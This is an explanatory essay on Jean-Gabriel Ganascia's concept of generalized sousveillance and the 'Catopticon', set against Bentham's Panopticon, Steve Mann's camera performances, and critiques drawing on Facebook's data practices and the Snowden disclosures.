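# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on sousveillance: "Voir et pouvoir" and the generalized sousveillance society

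## Who is Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, and what does sousveillance mean?

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a French computer scientist and philosopher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and the ethics of computing. In 2009 and 2010 he published a book and several papers about how society changes when almost everyone carries a camera and can publish what it records. Ganascia thought a society was taking shape in which anyone can record, share and see information about anyone, and he called this "generalized sousveillance". He distinguished it from surveillance, the more common worry, in which people in power keep others under sustained observation to gain information about them. He borrowed the word "sousveillance" from Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who had spent years walking into shops with a wearable camera to see how the staff would react.

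Ganascia came to the subject from the technical side. In 1983 he wrote a doctoral dissertation on knowledge-based systems (programs that reason from facts and rules supplied by people), and in 1987 a second thesis on symbolic learning, according to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*. He had also studied philosophy at the Sorbonne. From 1988 he was a professor at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris, now part of Sorbonne University, and he led a research team at its computer science laboratory, LIP6. The CNRS, France's national research centre, made him chairman of its ethics committee in September 2016. He held that post until 2021, according to INSEIT, a society for the ethics of information technology. He is now professor emeritus.

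Ganascia's books for the general public include *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), whose subtitle translates as "Should we fear artificial intelligence?" The book won the Roberval prize, according to Seuil's announcement of his later book *Servitudes virtuelles* (2022). Modern Diplomacy summarizes his view as being that machines smarter than humans are a myth inspired by science fiction. His earlier work on sousveillance also starts from a fear that comes from fiction, in that case George Orwell's.

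That earlier work consists of five main pieces, in this order:

- "The Great Catopticon", a paper for a computer ethics conference in Corfu in June 2009. "Catopticon" is Ganascia's name for the arrangement in which all can watch all.
- *Voir et pouvoir: qui nous surveille?* (2009), the book, which Le Pommier published in Paris. The title plays on *voir*, to see, and *pouvoir*, which means both "power" and "to be able"; the subtitle asks who is watching us.
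- *The Ethics of the Generalized Sousveillance*, a paper for the ETHICOMP conference in Tarragona in April 2010.
- *New Political Forms Induced by Generalized Sousveillance*, a paper for a symposium on networked democracy in Cluj, Romania, in June 2010.
- "The generalized sousveillance society", an article in the journal *Social Science Information*, also from 2010.

Ganascia also summarized the argument in an extended abstract of a couple of pages, written soon after June 2009. In it, he refers readers to *Voir et pouvoir* for examples of the Catopticon in modern life and for the ethical problems it raises.

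### Bentham's prison

Ganascia defines the generalized sousveillance society as the inverse of the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed at the end of the 18th century to make watching prisoners cheaper and more effective. Its cells form a ring around a central tower where the inspectors sit.

Ganascia draws three principles from the design. The first is transparency, since daylight passes through the cells and lets an inspector in the tower follow every movement inside them. The second he calls a "fundamental inequality", meaning that the prisoners cannot watch the inspectors who watch them. The third is isolation, meaning that the prisoners cannot communicate with each other.

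The savings come mostly from the inequality in who can see whom. Prisoners cannot see into the tower, so they cannot tell whether anyone is watching or, as Mann points out in *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"* (1998), whether a guard is there at all. One inspector can therefore do the work of many, and even an empty tower will work for a while. Prisoners are also isolated from one another, because if they could talk, they might share what they knew about the tower or act together. Bentham proposed the plan for schools, hospitals and workplaces as well as prisons.

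The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the building to illustrate modern power in *Surveiller et punir* (1975), translated as *Discipline and Punish*. He argued that its main effect was to keep the inmate in "a state of conscious and permanent visibility", so that inmates police themselves and the guards hardly need to use their power. Ganascia calls such a system a *dispositif*, a term he takes from Foucault and explains as a social arrangement that sums up the political structure of the society around it.

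### Mann's word

Mann started from a rule he kept meeting in department stores, which film their customers but forbid them to take photographs. His answer was to give individuals the same instruments so they could film back. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, describe this as an "inverse panopticon" and form the word "sousveillance" from the French *sous* (below) and *veiller* (to watch).

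Their best-known example is George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King after a traffic stop. The tape led to a trial that ended without a conviction, but a later federal trial convicted two of the officers. The other examples are customers photographing shopkeepers, taxi passengers photographing drivers, citizens photographing police officers who come to their doors, and residents posting satellite pictures of occupying troops online.

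A taxi driver is an odd example of someone "above" the passenger. The choice makes more sense given a 2001 remark by Mann, which A Way with Words quotes from the *Ottawa Citizen* in its entry on *sousveillance*. Mann explained that the cab has a camera that photographs the passenger, so a passenger who photographs the driver is doing the same in return. "Below" here means being subject to someone else's camera and has little to do with wealth or rank.

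Mann (2004), in a later paper also called *Sousveillance*, tried to clarify this. He defined surveillance as recording by a higher entity that is neither a peer of the people recorded nor a party to what they are doing. He divided sousveillance into a hierarchical kind, such as a citizen filming the police, and a personal kind, in which people record their own lives at eye level with no superior involved. He added that people often switch roles, since a cab driver today may be a passenger tomorrow. Personal sousveillance already weakens the word's link to hierarchy, and Ganascia would weaken it much further.

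Mann and his colleagues also had a political reason for preferring cameras to rules. They thought that regulation of surveillance was "as much pacifier as solution", because outside bodies would still hold the recordings and the people recorded would still have little say. Their aim was more equality between the watchers and the watched, rather than privacy, and it may require everybody to give up some privacy.

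Mann's word "sousveillance" dates from 2001, and the idea from 1998 at the latest, but some sources misdate the word. Ganascia and Lafargue (2023), reviewing *Jean-Paul Fourmentraux, Sousveillance*, both wrongly credit it to the 1998 article, and Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, wrongly traces it to the 2003 paper. The 1998 article contains most of the idea, including Bentham's tower and the cameras worn into shops, but Mann calls it "Reflectionism" there and never uses the word "sousveillance". The word appeared in print in 2001, in the *Ottawa Citizen* piece of 19 November and in the earliest citation in Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, where Mann announces that his new book introduces "the notion of sousveillance". He wrote that book, *Cyborg*, with Hal Niedzviecki. The *Oxford English Dictionary* added the word in June 2021, as MIT Media Lab's *New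 words list June 2021* records.

### Cameras in the shops

The 1998 article describes Mann's early performances. In one, Mann hid a camera in a pair of sunglasses and asked shop staff why they had cameras pointing at him. Typical replies were "Why are you so paranoid?" and "Only criminals are afraid of the cameras." He then took an ordinary video camera out of his satchel and pointed it at them. In another, he told staff that his manager required him to wear a camera so she could check that he was not reading magazines on company time. Staff who objected received a "Request for Deletion" form, on which they were to give their social security number and sign a statement that they were not trying to conceal a crime.

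Mann and colleagues report five more performances from 2001, which Mann and his students carried out in the streets, shops and malls of a large English-Canadian city. Hundreds of people watched or took part in each.

In the first, the wearer walked through busy evening streets with a computer and projector in a backpack, projecting live video of passers-by and a company's web address onto the pavement. People took it for advertising, asked what was for sale, and rarely minded appearing in it. The second added a concealed night-vision camera, which passers-by searched for, often with amusement. When the wearer moved from the street into a shopping mall, the interactions became less playful and a confrontation with security staff became more likely.

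In the third and most informative performance, the wearer had an obvious camera on his head that took a picture every 19 seconds, with a flash and a loud click. Staff often objected, citing company policy. But they tended to give way when the wearer seemed to have no choice, because the device had no controls, had jammed, or appeared to be screwed to his head. The objections also stopped if he used a telephone headset to tell an imaginary boss, loudly, that people seemed to be objecting. Mann and his colleagues arrange the responses on a scale. A wearer who *will not* stop filming provokes a confrontation, one who *may not* stop because of a contract gets a neutral response, and one who *cannot* stop usually gets away with it. They compare this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

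For the fourth performance, the performers first went into shops with hidden cameras and asked about the dark domes on the ceiling. Staff in one shop said the domes were temperature sensors, and a record store owner said they were light fittings. The performers then came back and played the recordings to staff on screens. For the fifth performance, they wore similar domes and carried a glossy brochure that presented the domes as fashion products. Once, several people entered a shop one after another, each wearing a larger dome than the last, until somebody complained.

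Staff also passed responsibility upwards. Some department store managers pretended to be clerks and told the performers that they needed the manager's permission. Managers blamed head office for the cameras, and head office blamed the insurers.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. The Canada Council for the Arts helped to pay for the performances, which were at least as much theatre as experiment. The paper doesn't report how many employees objected or how many relented, and the inventor of the equipment designed the performances, took part in them and helped to write them up. The paper also raises the question of whether Canadians defer to authority more than Americans do. Its conclusion that staff accepted being filmed only in the fourth performance is hard to reconcile with its fairly detailed description of staff accepting it in the third. Still, across the different set-ups,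 staff objected less to the camera than to a customer choosing to use it, and they tolerated the same camera on a supposed employee following orders.

If that is right, filming from below was an act of defiance in 2001, and it depended on a few people willing to make a scene. Mann and his colleagues end the paper by asking what would follow if everyone did it. They call people watching each other as equals "coveillance", and imagine a society in which everyone's actions are in theory open and accountable to everyone. They are not sure they would like such a society, and warn that universal watching might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure".

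### The fear of "Nineteen Eighty-Four"

By 2009, ordinary phones could do what Mann had needed a backpack for, and Ganascia described sousveillance by everyone as a present reality. He opens his abstract with a joke on the first line of the *Communist Manifesto*, writing that the world is haunted by the spectre of "Nineteen Eighty-Four", Orwell's novel about a state that watches its citizens at every moment.

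Ganascia takes the fear of surveillance seriously. He writes that webcams, radio-frequency tags and remote sensing can continuously record everybody's daily activities. Many developed countries already keep official data on their residents' health, employment, income, travel and digital communications, and data mining can combine these records. Readers of Orwell will naturally conclude that whoever controls this machinery will control everyone else.

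He objects that the conclusion depends on who can see the record. In Orwell's state, only the rulers can. If people put their recordings on the web, the same technology produces what Ganascia calls "total transparency among people", and people can watch those who dominate them. When the police beat young people on a subway platform, any onlooker with a phone can film the beating and publish it. His main example, then only weeks or months old, was the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, a young woman shot in the chest on 20 June 2009 during the protests against the result of Iran's presidential election. Bystanders filmed her death, and the video went around the world. Ganascia argues that such a death would have gone unnoticed in the old totalitarian countries.

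The example supports half of his case. Iran's government could not keep the killing secret, and bystanders could reach an audience without going through a central authority like the one in Bentham's tower. But the video doesn't show that the government had lost any of its ability to watch people in the street, including those filming.

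## What is the Catopticon, and who holds power in it?

Ganascia derived the Catopticon by reversing Bentham's prison, the Panopticon. His 2010 article, quoted by Bucholski (2016) in *Surveillance and sousveillance on Facebook*, defines it as an arrangement that "allows everybody to communicate with everybody and removes surveyors from the watchtower". In his abstract, Ganascia gives the Catopticon three principles, one for each of the three he had drawn from the Panopticon.

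| | Panopticon | Catopticon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Inspectors can see everything in the cells | Everybody can see everything in society |
| Watching | Inspectors watch prisoners, who cannot watch back | Everybody can watch everybody |
| Communication | Prisoners cannot communicate with each other | Everybody can communicate with everybody |

The Catopticon keeps the prison's transparency and extends it from the cells to the people who used to sit in the tower. A prisoner who moved there would be as visible as before, but he could now look at other people and talk to them.

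People in the Catopticon are equal in whom they may watch. Ganascia writes that everybody gains the ability to watch everybody, "and consequently to control" them. Control doesn't clearly follow, because a stranger with a web browser usually can't punish people for what they're seen doing, as Bentham's inspectors could.

Watching matters because people can communicate what they see. Someone who films a beating but cannot show the film to anyone has little more than a private memory of it. In another passage that Bucholski quotes, Ganascia points out that only powerful institutions, such as states and rich companies, could once broadcast widely, whereas now anyone with something to say can say it on the web. He later described this history in an engineer's terms. Ordinary speech carries a message to one person or to a group. Newspapers, and then radio and television, let one sender reach everybody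 at once, but few people owned a newspaper or a transmitter. During the Arab Spring in 2011, students in Tunisia and Egypt could send out videos of events in the streets without the backing of an organization. Ganascia says this would have been impossible in China twenty years earlier. That is too strong as it stands, because foreign television crews got pictures of the Tiananmen Square crackdown out of the country in 1989, although they were professionals with broadcasters behind them.

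### What "generalized" adds

*The new ethical trilemma* (Ganascia, 2011) describes Mann's original version of sousveillance, in which the person recording usually takes part in the event, the other people there know about the recording, and the recorder gives everyone free access to it. Generalized sousveillance doesn't require a participant to make the recording or anyone to know about it. Thomsen quotes a passage from the 2010 article in which Ganascia extends the term to personal data that people share and to "anonymous records generated by automatic devices", such as security cameras.

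Including security cameras is surprising, because Mann had set out to respond to them, but it makes sense if what matters is who can see the recording. On that reading, a camera whose footage only a guard can see belongs to the Panopticon, but it becomes part of the Catopticon once anyone can watch that footage on the web. Thomsen also treats public access as one of the features that characterize sousveillance for Ganascia.

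Ganascia's example of personal sharing is Jennifer Ringley, who in 1996, at age twenty, began streaming pictures of her life from a webcam. According to Bucholski's account of the article, she continued for seven years, and her website drew three million visits a day. She was letting strangers see into her room, without filming a superior or being filmed by one.

Bucholski thinks Facebook later let anyone become a Jennifer Ringley, and he finds all three principles of the Catopticon in the site as it was in 2015. His best evidence is the "Ticker", a strip in the corner of the page that showed users what their friends were doing at that moment, such as commenting on a photograph or making a new friend. It did not ask the friends for permission each time. By default, all users appeared in their friends' Tickers and could watch those friends in return. Bucholski also argues that the company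 watched all its users from above, so he calls Facebook a Panopticon as well.

### The street and the subway

The video of Neda Agha-Soltan's death in Tehran is an example of transparency combined with communication. Ganascia considers it typical of a society in which people can see everything without the powerful knowing, even when the powerful forbid them to share what they see.

His other street example, an onlooker filming police officers as they beat young people, is closer to what Mann meant by sousveillance because the camera points at the people with power. The Tehran video showed the victim, and viewers learned about the state from what had happened to her. Both videos could embarrass a government, but only the one of the police officers identifies someone a court or a superior could punish.

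The subway is a more ambitious example because it concerns a whole institution. Ganascia claims that the modern subway is a Catopticon, whereas the 20th-century subway followed the model of the Panopticon. He makes the comparison in one sentence of the abstract, attributes the change to the extensive use of information technology, and refers readers to *Voir et pouvoir* for more on such examples. His principles suggest how the argument might go. In the older subway, staff could watch the platforms on screens that passengers never saw, and passengers underground could hardly reach anyone outside. Passengers now carry phones, so they can film the staff, the police and one another, and send the footage out within minutes.

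The control room and its screens are still there. If this comparison is right, phones have added a Catopticon to the old Panopticon without replacing it. Ganascia made a similar point in 2011, writing that a vertical logic of surveillance increasingly coexists with a horizontal logic of sousveillance. In the earlier abstract he goes further, saying that the "infosphere", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for the whole world of information and the beings that live in it, mostly has the structure of one huge Catopticon covering the planet.

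### When everyone can watch everyone

How much the equality matters depends on how much people can actually watch. The round numbers below are invented to illustrate this and are not Ganascia's.

When one inspector in a tower watches 100 prisoners, there are 100 watching relations, all from the inspector to a prisoner. Without the tower, if all 101 people are equals, each can watch the 100 others, so there are 101 × 100 = 10,100 possible relations.

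Nobody has time to keep up with 100 people, though. If each person can follow ten, people use only 1,010 of the 10,100 relations the Catopticon allows, or 10%. That share shrinks as the group grows, because the number of possible relations rises roughly with the square of the population, while each person's time stays the same. Among a million people who each follow ten others, only about one possible relation in 100,000 is in use.

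Suppose 101 people each watch ten others. If they spread their attention evenly, everyone has ten watchers. If they all include the same five people among their ten (except that the five can't watch themselves), each of the five has 100 watchers, for a total of 500. That leaves 510 for the other 96 people, or about five each. So 5% of the people get almost half of the attention, although everyone still has the same right to watch and to publish.

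Ganascia generalizes from such situations that where information is too abundant, power goes far more often to those who are seen than to those who watch. He traces this thesis to his work of 2009 and 2010. The ability to see is scarce in the prison, where only the inspectors have it. Because everybody has it in the Catopticon, it gives nobody an advantage, and an audience is scarce instead.

One of Ganascia's later examples shows the influence that an audience can give people. In about 2009, the French government ran a flu vaccination campaign without involving general practitioners, and some of them attacked it online with what he calls misleading information about the vaccine's dangers. Readers downloaded one of these articles more than 1.5 million times. The campaign failed because the public did not accept it, and Ganascia is certain that the doctors played a part. Without watching anybody,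 a few doctors had reached an audience that only a ministry or a large newspaper could have reached before. The number of downloads doesn't show how many readers changed their minds, though, and some may have looked for the article because they already had doubts.

Being seen can also ruin people. A police officer in a video of a beating may have an enormous, unwanted audience. Agha-Soltan gained nothing from her audience, although the protesters' cause may have benefited. The thesis works best for people who, like Ringley, want an audience and have some say in what it sees. Others are watched by more people than Bentham's prisoners were, but their situation is much the same.

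### The digital halo

If power depends on an audience, it matters how people choose what to look at. Ganascia explains this choice with the idea of a "digital halo". It now costs next to nothing to record a scene, copy the recording and send it around the world, so there is far more to look at than anyone could take in, even with powerful machines. People therefore have to choose what to look at before they know whether it is worth their time. Ganascia concludes that they go by cues of which they are largely unconscious, and that these cues surround an item like a halo and attract people to it. A large number of views or a familiar face would presumably be among these cues.

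He also calls the halo a digital "aura", after the German critic Walter Benjamin. In the 1930s Benjamin argued that a work of art has an aura, a feeling of distance that comes from its uniqueness and its place in a tradition, and that photography and film were destroying it by making copies. Ganascia suggests that digital copying, which is nearly free, has brought back something like the aura, because people faced with too many copies again respond to some of them for reasons they do not consciously control. The one large difference he sees is that Benjamin's aura connected people with a distant past, while the digital one attracts them with possibilities that are still open.

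The argument that people must choose before they look is a good one, but it doesn't show that they choose unconsciously. A woman who opens only the links her newspaper recommends also chooses articles without reading them, and she knows why. Ganascia presents the parallel with Benjamin as a hypothesis and does not test it. The parallel is also little help in predicting which of two videos will find an audience.

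### Ranking among equals

Ganascia's argument is stronger when he discusses what he calls "distinction processes", by which some people or things come to stand out among formal equals. Anyone can see how these processes work, at least in outline. His examples are search engines such as Google, voting procedures, and the kind of reputation traders build on eBay, and he thinks their economic and political importance is growing.

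Web search, voting and eBay feedback all start from equality and end in a ranking. Anyone may put up a web page, but a search engine has to list pages in some order, and people rarely read far down the list. Every voter has one vote, but the count still produces a winner and losers. On eBay, buyers leave feedback about sellers, and the site displays each seller's score beside their name. Two people offering the same camera at the same price are hardly equals if one has 2,000 good reports and the other has none. People who used to do the judging can also be rated by those they judged. Ganascia later mentioned websites where students rate their professors and patients rate their doctors.

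Choosing by reputation is not unfair in itself, since people with 10,100 possible relations and time for 1,010 need some way to choose, and a good reputation may well be deserved. But Ganascia worries that people can rig the ranking. His example is "spamdexing" (from "spam" and "indexing"), which means manipulating a search engine so that it ranks a page higher than it deserves. The page's owner can fill it with popular search terms that visitors never see, or set up dozens of dummy sites that all link to it. The search engine then ranks the page as if many people found it useful.

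Ganascia writes that such techniques could produce new inequalities and new injustices, and the group of 101 illustrates who would lose. Suppose one of the 96 people with about five watchers finds a trick that gets all 100 others to watch him. People still have time to follow only ten others, so each new watcher must have dropped somebody. If they all keep following the five stars, the loss falls on the remaining 95 people, who go from about five watchers each to about four. Those 95 can still speak and watch, but they may never learn why their audience shrank.

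### Two lists of ethical problems

Ganascia lists separate ethical problems for the Panopticon and the Catopticon. He writes that most of computer ethics had until then used the Panopticon as an example of what to avoid. It followed that society should limit what the people in the tower can see and let the people in the cells communicate freely. Privacy, in this view, limits what a central power can find out about people and misuse. He also lists free speech and democracy under the Panopticon, because information technology changes the relation between the central power and everyone else.

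More surprisingly, he puts identity theft and cybercrime on the same list because, he says, they spoil free and authentic communication among citizens. But stealing someone's identity online doesn't require a central watchtower. It depends on strangers being able to reach one another directly, so it would fit the Catopticon at least as well.

Ganascia names anonymity and the distinction processes as the Catopticon's two main problems. The old remedies, privacy laws and more freedom to communicate, do little about an unfair ranking. For example, a privacy law doesn't help an honest seller whose rival buys fake praise, and the seller is already free to communicate. The seller needs a reputation system that is hard to cheat and someone to complain to when it goes wrong.

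Anonymity is a less obvious problem, because Ganascia's abstract does not say whether he fears too little of it or too much. Total transparency leaves hardly any room for anonymity, and a bystander in Tehran who posted a video under her own name would have taken a serious risk. However, someone who films or rates people under a false name can see without being seen, which was the great advantage of the inspectors in Bentham's tower. A ban on anonymity would remove that advantage, but it would also expose the bystander.

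Privacy also remains a concern in the Catopticon. In his abstract, Ganascia says only that the main problems go beyond privacy, and by 2011 he held that a decentralized arrangement puts it at stake as well. He refers there to *Nano-technology and privacy*, a paper co-written by the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. The paper argues that invisible tags and sensors will raise privacy problems through constant observation at many scattered points, whether or not a central power collects the results. People would then need protection from a neighbour with a sensor as well as from the state.

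## Do his definition and his claim of equality stand up?

Ganascia built "generalized sousveillance" on Mann's word "sousveillance", so that word has to mean something distinct from surveillance. Thomsen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, thinks that it doesn't. He considered and rejected six conditions that might separate the two, and advised academics to stop using the word.

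Thomsen defines surveillance as observing someone extensively enough, by a method that could work, in order to get information about that person. Glancing at a fellow passenger's scarf is too brief to count, though noting her clothes every day might. Casting her horoscope isn't surveillance either, because a horoscope can't reveal anything about her. The definition leaves open whether the watcher is powerful and whether the watching is wrong.

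He then adds one condition at a time to see whether it turns this into a definition of sousveillance. He assumes that people who use the word mean an alternative to surveillance, not a type of it. A condition therefore fails if the resulting definition includes something that most people would call surveillance.

### Six conditions

The obvious candidate is that the watcher has less power than the person watched. Thomsen objects that power could mean wealth, strength, status or legal privilege, and that it is hard to say how large the gap must be. His main objection rests on three cases. A lone Swedish agent in Moscow during the Cold War shadows a group of KGB agents. A poor, isolated immigrant stakes out a Hollywood celebrity's holiday home, hoping to sell photographs to the tabloids. A small farmer puts up cameras against saboteurs from a vast farming company that wants the land. All three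 are watching someone more powerful, yet they seem to be carrying out surveillance.

Openness doesn't distinguish sousveillance from surveillance. Mann's performers wore cameras openly on their heads, but many security cameras are also in plain view, with signs announcing them. Publishing the recording doesn't distinguish sousveillance either, because paparazzi take photographs so that newspapers will print them.

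Reciprocity is neither sufficient nor necessary for sousveillance. If the KGB were also following the Swedish agent, the watching would be reciprocal, but each side would be carrying out surveillance of the other. A bystander who discreetly films police officers making a violent arrest is about as clear a case of sousveillance as there is, yet a test of reciprocity would exclude her because the officers aren't watching her.

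Thomsen did not find the last two ideas in the literature and supplied them himself. The first is that institutions carry out surveillance while private individuals carry out sousveillance. A stalker who photographs her victim and listens at the windows with a laser microphone is a counterexample, because she is a private individual and is surely carrying out surveillance. The second is that sousveillance is the morally good kind of watching. Thomsen imagines motorists who photograph mobile speed cameras and share the locations so that other drivers can speed without being caught. These motorists seem to be practising sousveillance, but they make the roads more dangerous. Surveillance can also do good, as when police watch a gang to prevent a murder.

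The motorists are a weak example because Thomsen defines surveillance as the observation of people, and a speed camera is a thing. Replacing the camera with police officers using speed guns would fix the example.

Ganascia's assumption that nothing can be both surveillance and sousveillance matters more. If sousveillance is just surveillance by the weaker party, the Swedish agent is doing both and there is no puzzle. Mann could also reply that his 2004 definition, in which surveillance comes from a higher entity, already excludes the agent. That would save the distinction, but he would have to deny that a spy who follows people around Moscow is carrying out surveillance.

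Thomsen also tests each condition separately, but the conditions work better in combination. Suppose sousveillance requires the watcher to have less power than the watched, to act openly and to publish the result. The spy and presumably the paparazzo hide, and the farmer publishes nothing, so none of the three cases qualifies. But the bystander who films the arrest discreetly doesn't qualify either. The combination fits Mann's performances in shops much better than it fits the onlookers with phones on whom Ganascia relies.

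Thomsen recommends that academics replace "sousveillance" with "civilians performing surveillance against their governments". But he requires surveillance to be extensive, and someone who films a beating for thirty seconds may not meet that requirement. His phrase may therefore fit the central example of sousveillance worse than the word it replaces.

### A society, not an act

Ganascia's best defence is that he was describing a society, not a kind of act. A film of an arrest may look the same whoever made it, but it matters to people in a society whether only the police can make and show such films or anyone can.

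Some of his wording supports this defence. In a passage of the 2010 article that Thomsen quotes, Ganascia writes that surveillance societies were centralized and hierarchical, whereas the new society is "strictly egalitarian" and spread evenly across the world. None of the counterexamples contradicts that claim, since spies and stalkers can exist in any society.

But this defence makes his claim a factual one about who can watch whom across a whole society, and that claim is false if some people can see far more than the rest. The defence also makes "sousveillance" a poor name, because nobody watches from below in a society of equals. Mann's "coveillance" would have been better.

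Ganascia doesn't keep to the defence either. Thomsen also quotes him saying that in sousveillance "the watchers are socially below those who are watched". In his abstract, Ganascia follows Mann in describing a regime where powerful people are watched by "those whom they dominate". Shortly afterwards he writes that the Catopticon has no hierarchy. People who dominate others are above them, so the two descriptions can't both be true of one society without some explanation.

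When Ganascia discusses the video of Neda Agha-Soltan's death, he describes a society in which everybody can see everything even if the powerful forbid people to spread it. This society has both equality and rulers who issue prohibitions. Applying "below" to Mann's sousveillance and "egalitarian" to the generalized kind might help, and roughly follows the order in which the abstract introduces them, but it doesn't account for this description.

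A better reading is that "below" refers to rank and "egalitarian" refers to who can watch whom. A minister still outranks a bus driver, but each can film the other and publish the result. Ganascia encourages this reading when he explains "no hierarchy" as "no central tower". It makes his position consistent and fairly plausible, but it also makes "strictly egalitarian" an exaggeration. His claim is then that people are equally able to watch one another, which evidence can test.

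### Facebook's tower

Bucholski's student paper is such a test, limited to Facebook. He read the site's Terms of Service and Data Policy, both in the versions of 30 January 2015, to examine who controlled users' data and how that affected the balance of power. He then compared Facebook with Foucault's account of the Panopticon and with Ganascia's Catopticon.

Under these documents, people who posted something granted Facebook a "transferable" and "sub-licensable" licence to use it, so the company could pass it on to others without naming them. Deleted material could stay in backup copies for an unspecified "reasonable" period. Facebook collected private messages, the time and place of photographs, and how often and how long people used the site. It also collected information about people who had never joined, from friends who uploaded their pictures or contact details, and it followed users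 to other websites through the "Like" button. Users had to give true details about themselves and report a changed mobile number within 48 hours. Bucholski adds that Facebook never told them how much of their time it was taking up.

He concludes that Facebook works as a Panopticon and checks this against four techniques that Foucault found in disciplinary institutions. Facebook encloses people behind a login, gives each of them an account that resembles a cell, assigns every part of the page a function, and ranks and sorts its users. For instance, it could tell an advertiser about a 25-year-old woman in Madrid who liked software engineering. The list of what Facebook collected is better evidence for his conclusion than these four techniques, which fit so loosely that a public library that issues cards and sorts its books by subject would pass much of the same test.

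Bucholski also finds Ganascia's three principles in the site, so he concludes that surveillance and sousveillance are "two sides of the same coin", differing only in the direction of the gaze. He argues that neither the company nor its users hold the power alone, because the company needs users to make money and the users need the site for their social lives.

That ending suggests more balance between Facebook and its users than Bucholski's evidence supports. He writes that users "similarly surveil Facebook", but his examples are of users watching one another, or of Arab Spring protesters telling the world about their governments. None shows a user finding out which companies had received their data. Earlier in the paper, he had concluded that the two policies left users "comparatively disempowered".

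The study has other limits. A company's policies set out what it reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. Bucholski also misreads "non-exclusive" in the licence as letting Facebook share users' data with third parties, when it means that users can still license the same photograph to somebody else. Neither point removes the inequality. He found something like a Catopticon among the users, inside a Panopticon that belongs to the company.

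Limited attention makes the inequality larger. In a group of 101 people who can each follow ten others, everyone misses 90% of what is open to them, but a company that runs the site can record all 101 and who is looking at whom. In *Pour en finir avec la transparence réciproque*, a French article against "reciprocal transparency", Fanouillère argues more generally that people differ enormously in their power and resources to use information, and that seeing something is not the same as understanding it. Fanouillère is criticizing David Brin, an American science fiction writer who imagined a city where everyone can look through every camera in his book *The Transparent Society* (1998). The objection also applies to the Catopticon.

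### What Snowden disclosed

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about how American and British intelligence agencies collected digital communications. Bakir (2015) describes them in *Veillant Panoptic Assemblage*. Under the PRISM programme, the US National Security Agency took data from the servers of companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple, not necessarily with the companies' consent. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped the fibre-optic cables that carried between 10% and 25% of the world's internet traffic into British territory. Another American programme tracked mobile phones to find possible associates of known targets by looking for people whose movements crossed theirs.

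PRISM began in 2007, two years before Ganascia published *Voir et pouvoir*. He could hardly have known about it, but centralized surveillance was already under way when he described a society without it.

Bakir, who does not mention Ganascia, discusses Mann's later term "veillance", which covers watching in every direction, and his hope that watching from above and from below might balance. She describes the situation after Snowden as "profoundly unequal mutual watching". People record themselves and one another, companies collect the results, and states take them from the companies. Bakir, Feilzer and McStay (2017), in *Introducing Veillance and Transparency*, use "veillance" for mutual watching between organizations and individuals, which does not imply that the two are equal.

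This is a more serious problem for Ganascia than if the tower merely survived next to the Catopticon. If states can reuse what people share, every video citizens post of one another gives the people in the tower more to look at, and facial recognition software would let them learn more from each one. Bakir also points out that people who film the powerful need anonymity if the practice is to spread, and that mass surveillance takes it away.

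The British parliament's intelligence committee disputed the word "mass", replying that the agencies had neither the resources nor the desire to intercept everyone's communications. Bakir answers that technology improves and that governments' desires change, especially after terrorist attacks.

Snowden's leak partly supports Ganascia. One man exposed two of the most secretive organizations in the world, and in June 2015 the United States limited the bulk collection of its citizens' telephone records. But he needed help. He took the documents to the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the film-maker Laura Poitras, who relied on newspapers for editors, technical experts and lawyers, and the legal fees cost millions of dollars. Bakir doubts that the story would have attracted similar attention if Snowden had posted the files on the web by himself. This fits Ganascia's own view that anyone can publish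 but an audience is much harder to get.

### Voluntary servitude

Many people knew about this surveillance after 2013 and went on using the same websites. In *Panopticism is not Enough*, Romele, Gallino and colleagues (2017) try to explain why. They do not mention Ganascia either, but their history of the field helps to place his work. They write that in the 2000s scholars treated social media mainly as a way for people to watch each other, a reversed Panopticon with the user in the middle and the other users all around. Scholars returned to the classic Panopticon later, as companies built businesses on personal data. Ganascia's papers date from around the time of this shift. Facebook began spreading its "Like" button to outside websites in April 2010, the month he presented his paper in Tarragona.

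Users seem to have been slower than scholars to turn their attention back to surveillance from above. Romele and colleagues cite Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, who found in 2012 that Facebook members were showing less to the public over time but more to their friends. In sharing more with friends, they also disclosed more to Facebook, to other companies' apps and indirectly to advertisers, often without realizing it.

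Romele and colleagues argue that people submit to surveillance knowingly, and not only because companies pressure or mislead them, as is usually said. They take the idea from Étienne de La Boétie, a 16th-century French writer who asked how one man could tyrannize millions. He answered that the tyrant has "enough eyes to spy upon you" only because his subjects lend him theirs, and that he would fall if they all stopped doing so. The modern example is Facebook's advertising settings, introduced in 2014. Users who adjust them see just as many advertisements, but help the company target those advertisements better.

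If this is right, an equal ability to watch would free nobody, because the users would be sustaining the surveillance themselves. But Romele and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and leave the testing to others, and one piece of their evidence counts against it. In a survey of 1,506 Americans, Turow, Hennessy and Draper found that people were resigned to losing control of their data and thought it futile to resist. Romele and colleagues say this resignation is what they mean by voluntary servitude. But people who believe they have no choice are not submitting voluntarily, and La Boétie's argument depends on subjects being able to stop if they wanted to.

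Ganascia later took up the word "servitude" himself, with a different explanation. In Seuil's announcement of *Servitudes virtuelles*, he says people are probably less constrained than they used to be but increasingly deceived. The people in his book don't know how others manipulate the data around them, whereas Romele and colleagues describe people who know, or could easily find out, and carry on.

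### Was Ganascia an optimist?

Bucholski introduces Ganascia right after describing the "optimist narrative" of internet enthusiasts. Fanouillère lists him with Brin and Mann among those who see a chance to rebalance power between rulers and ruled and urge people to use digital technology against the powerful. One was a student and the other was adapting a master's thesis, so their readings are weak evidence of how scholars in general read Ganascia.

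Ganascia is mostly describing a change, not campaigning for it, though it is easy to see why he might be read as a campaigner. He answers the fear of Orwell's state with onlookers who film the police, and in the 2010 article, as Bucholski quotes it, he writes that sousveillance can serve "to denounce abuse". But his remark about freedom in that article is guarded, since he writes only that the new techniques "appear to promote individual autonomy". He also warned that rigged rankings could create new inequalities.

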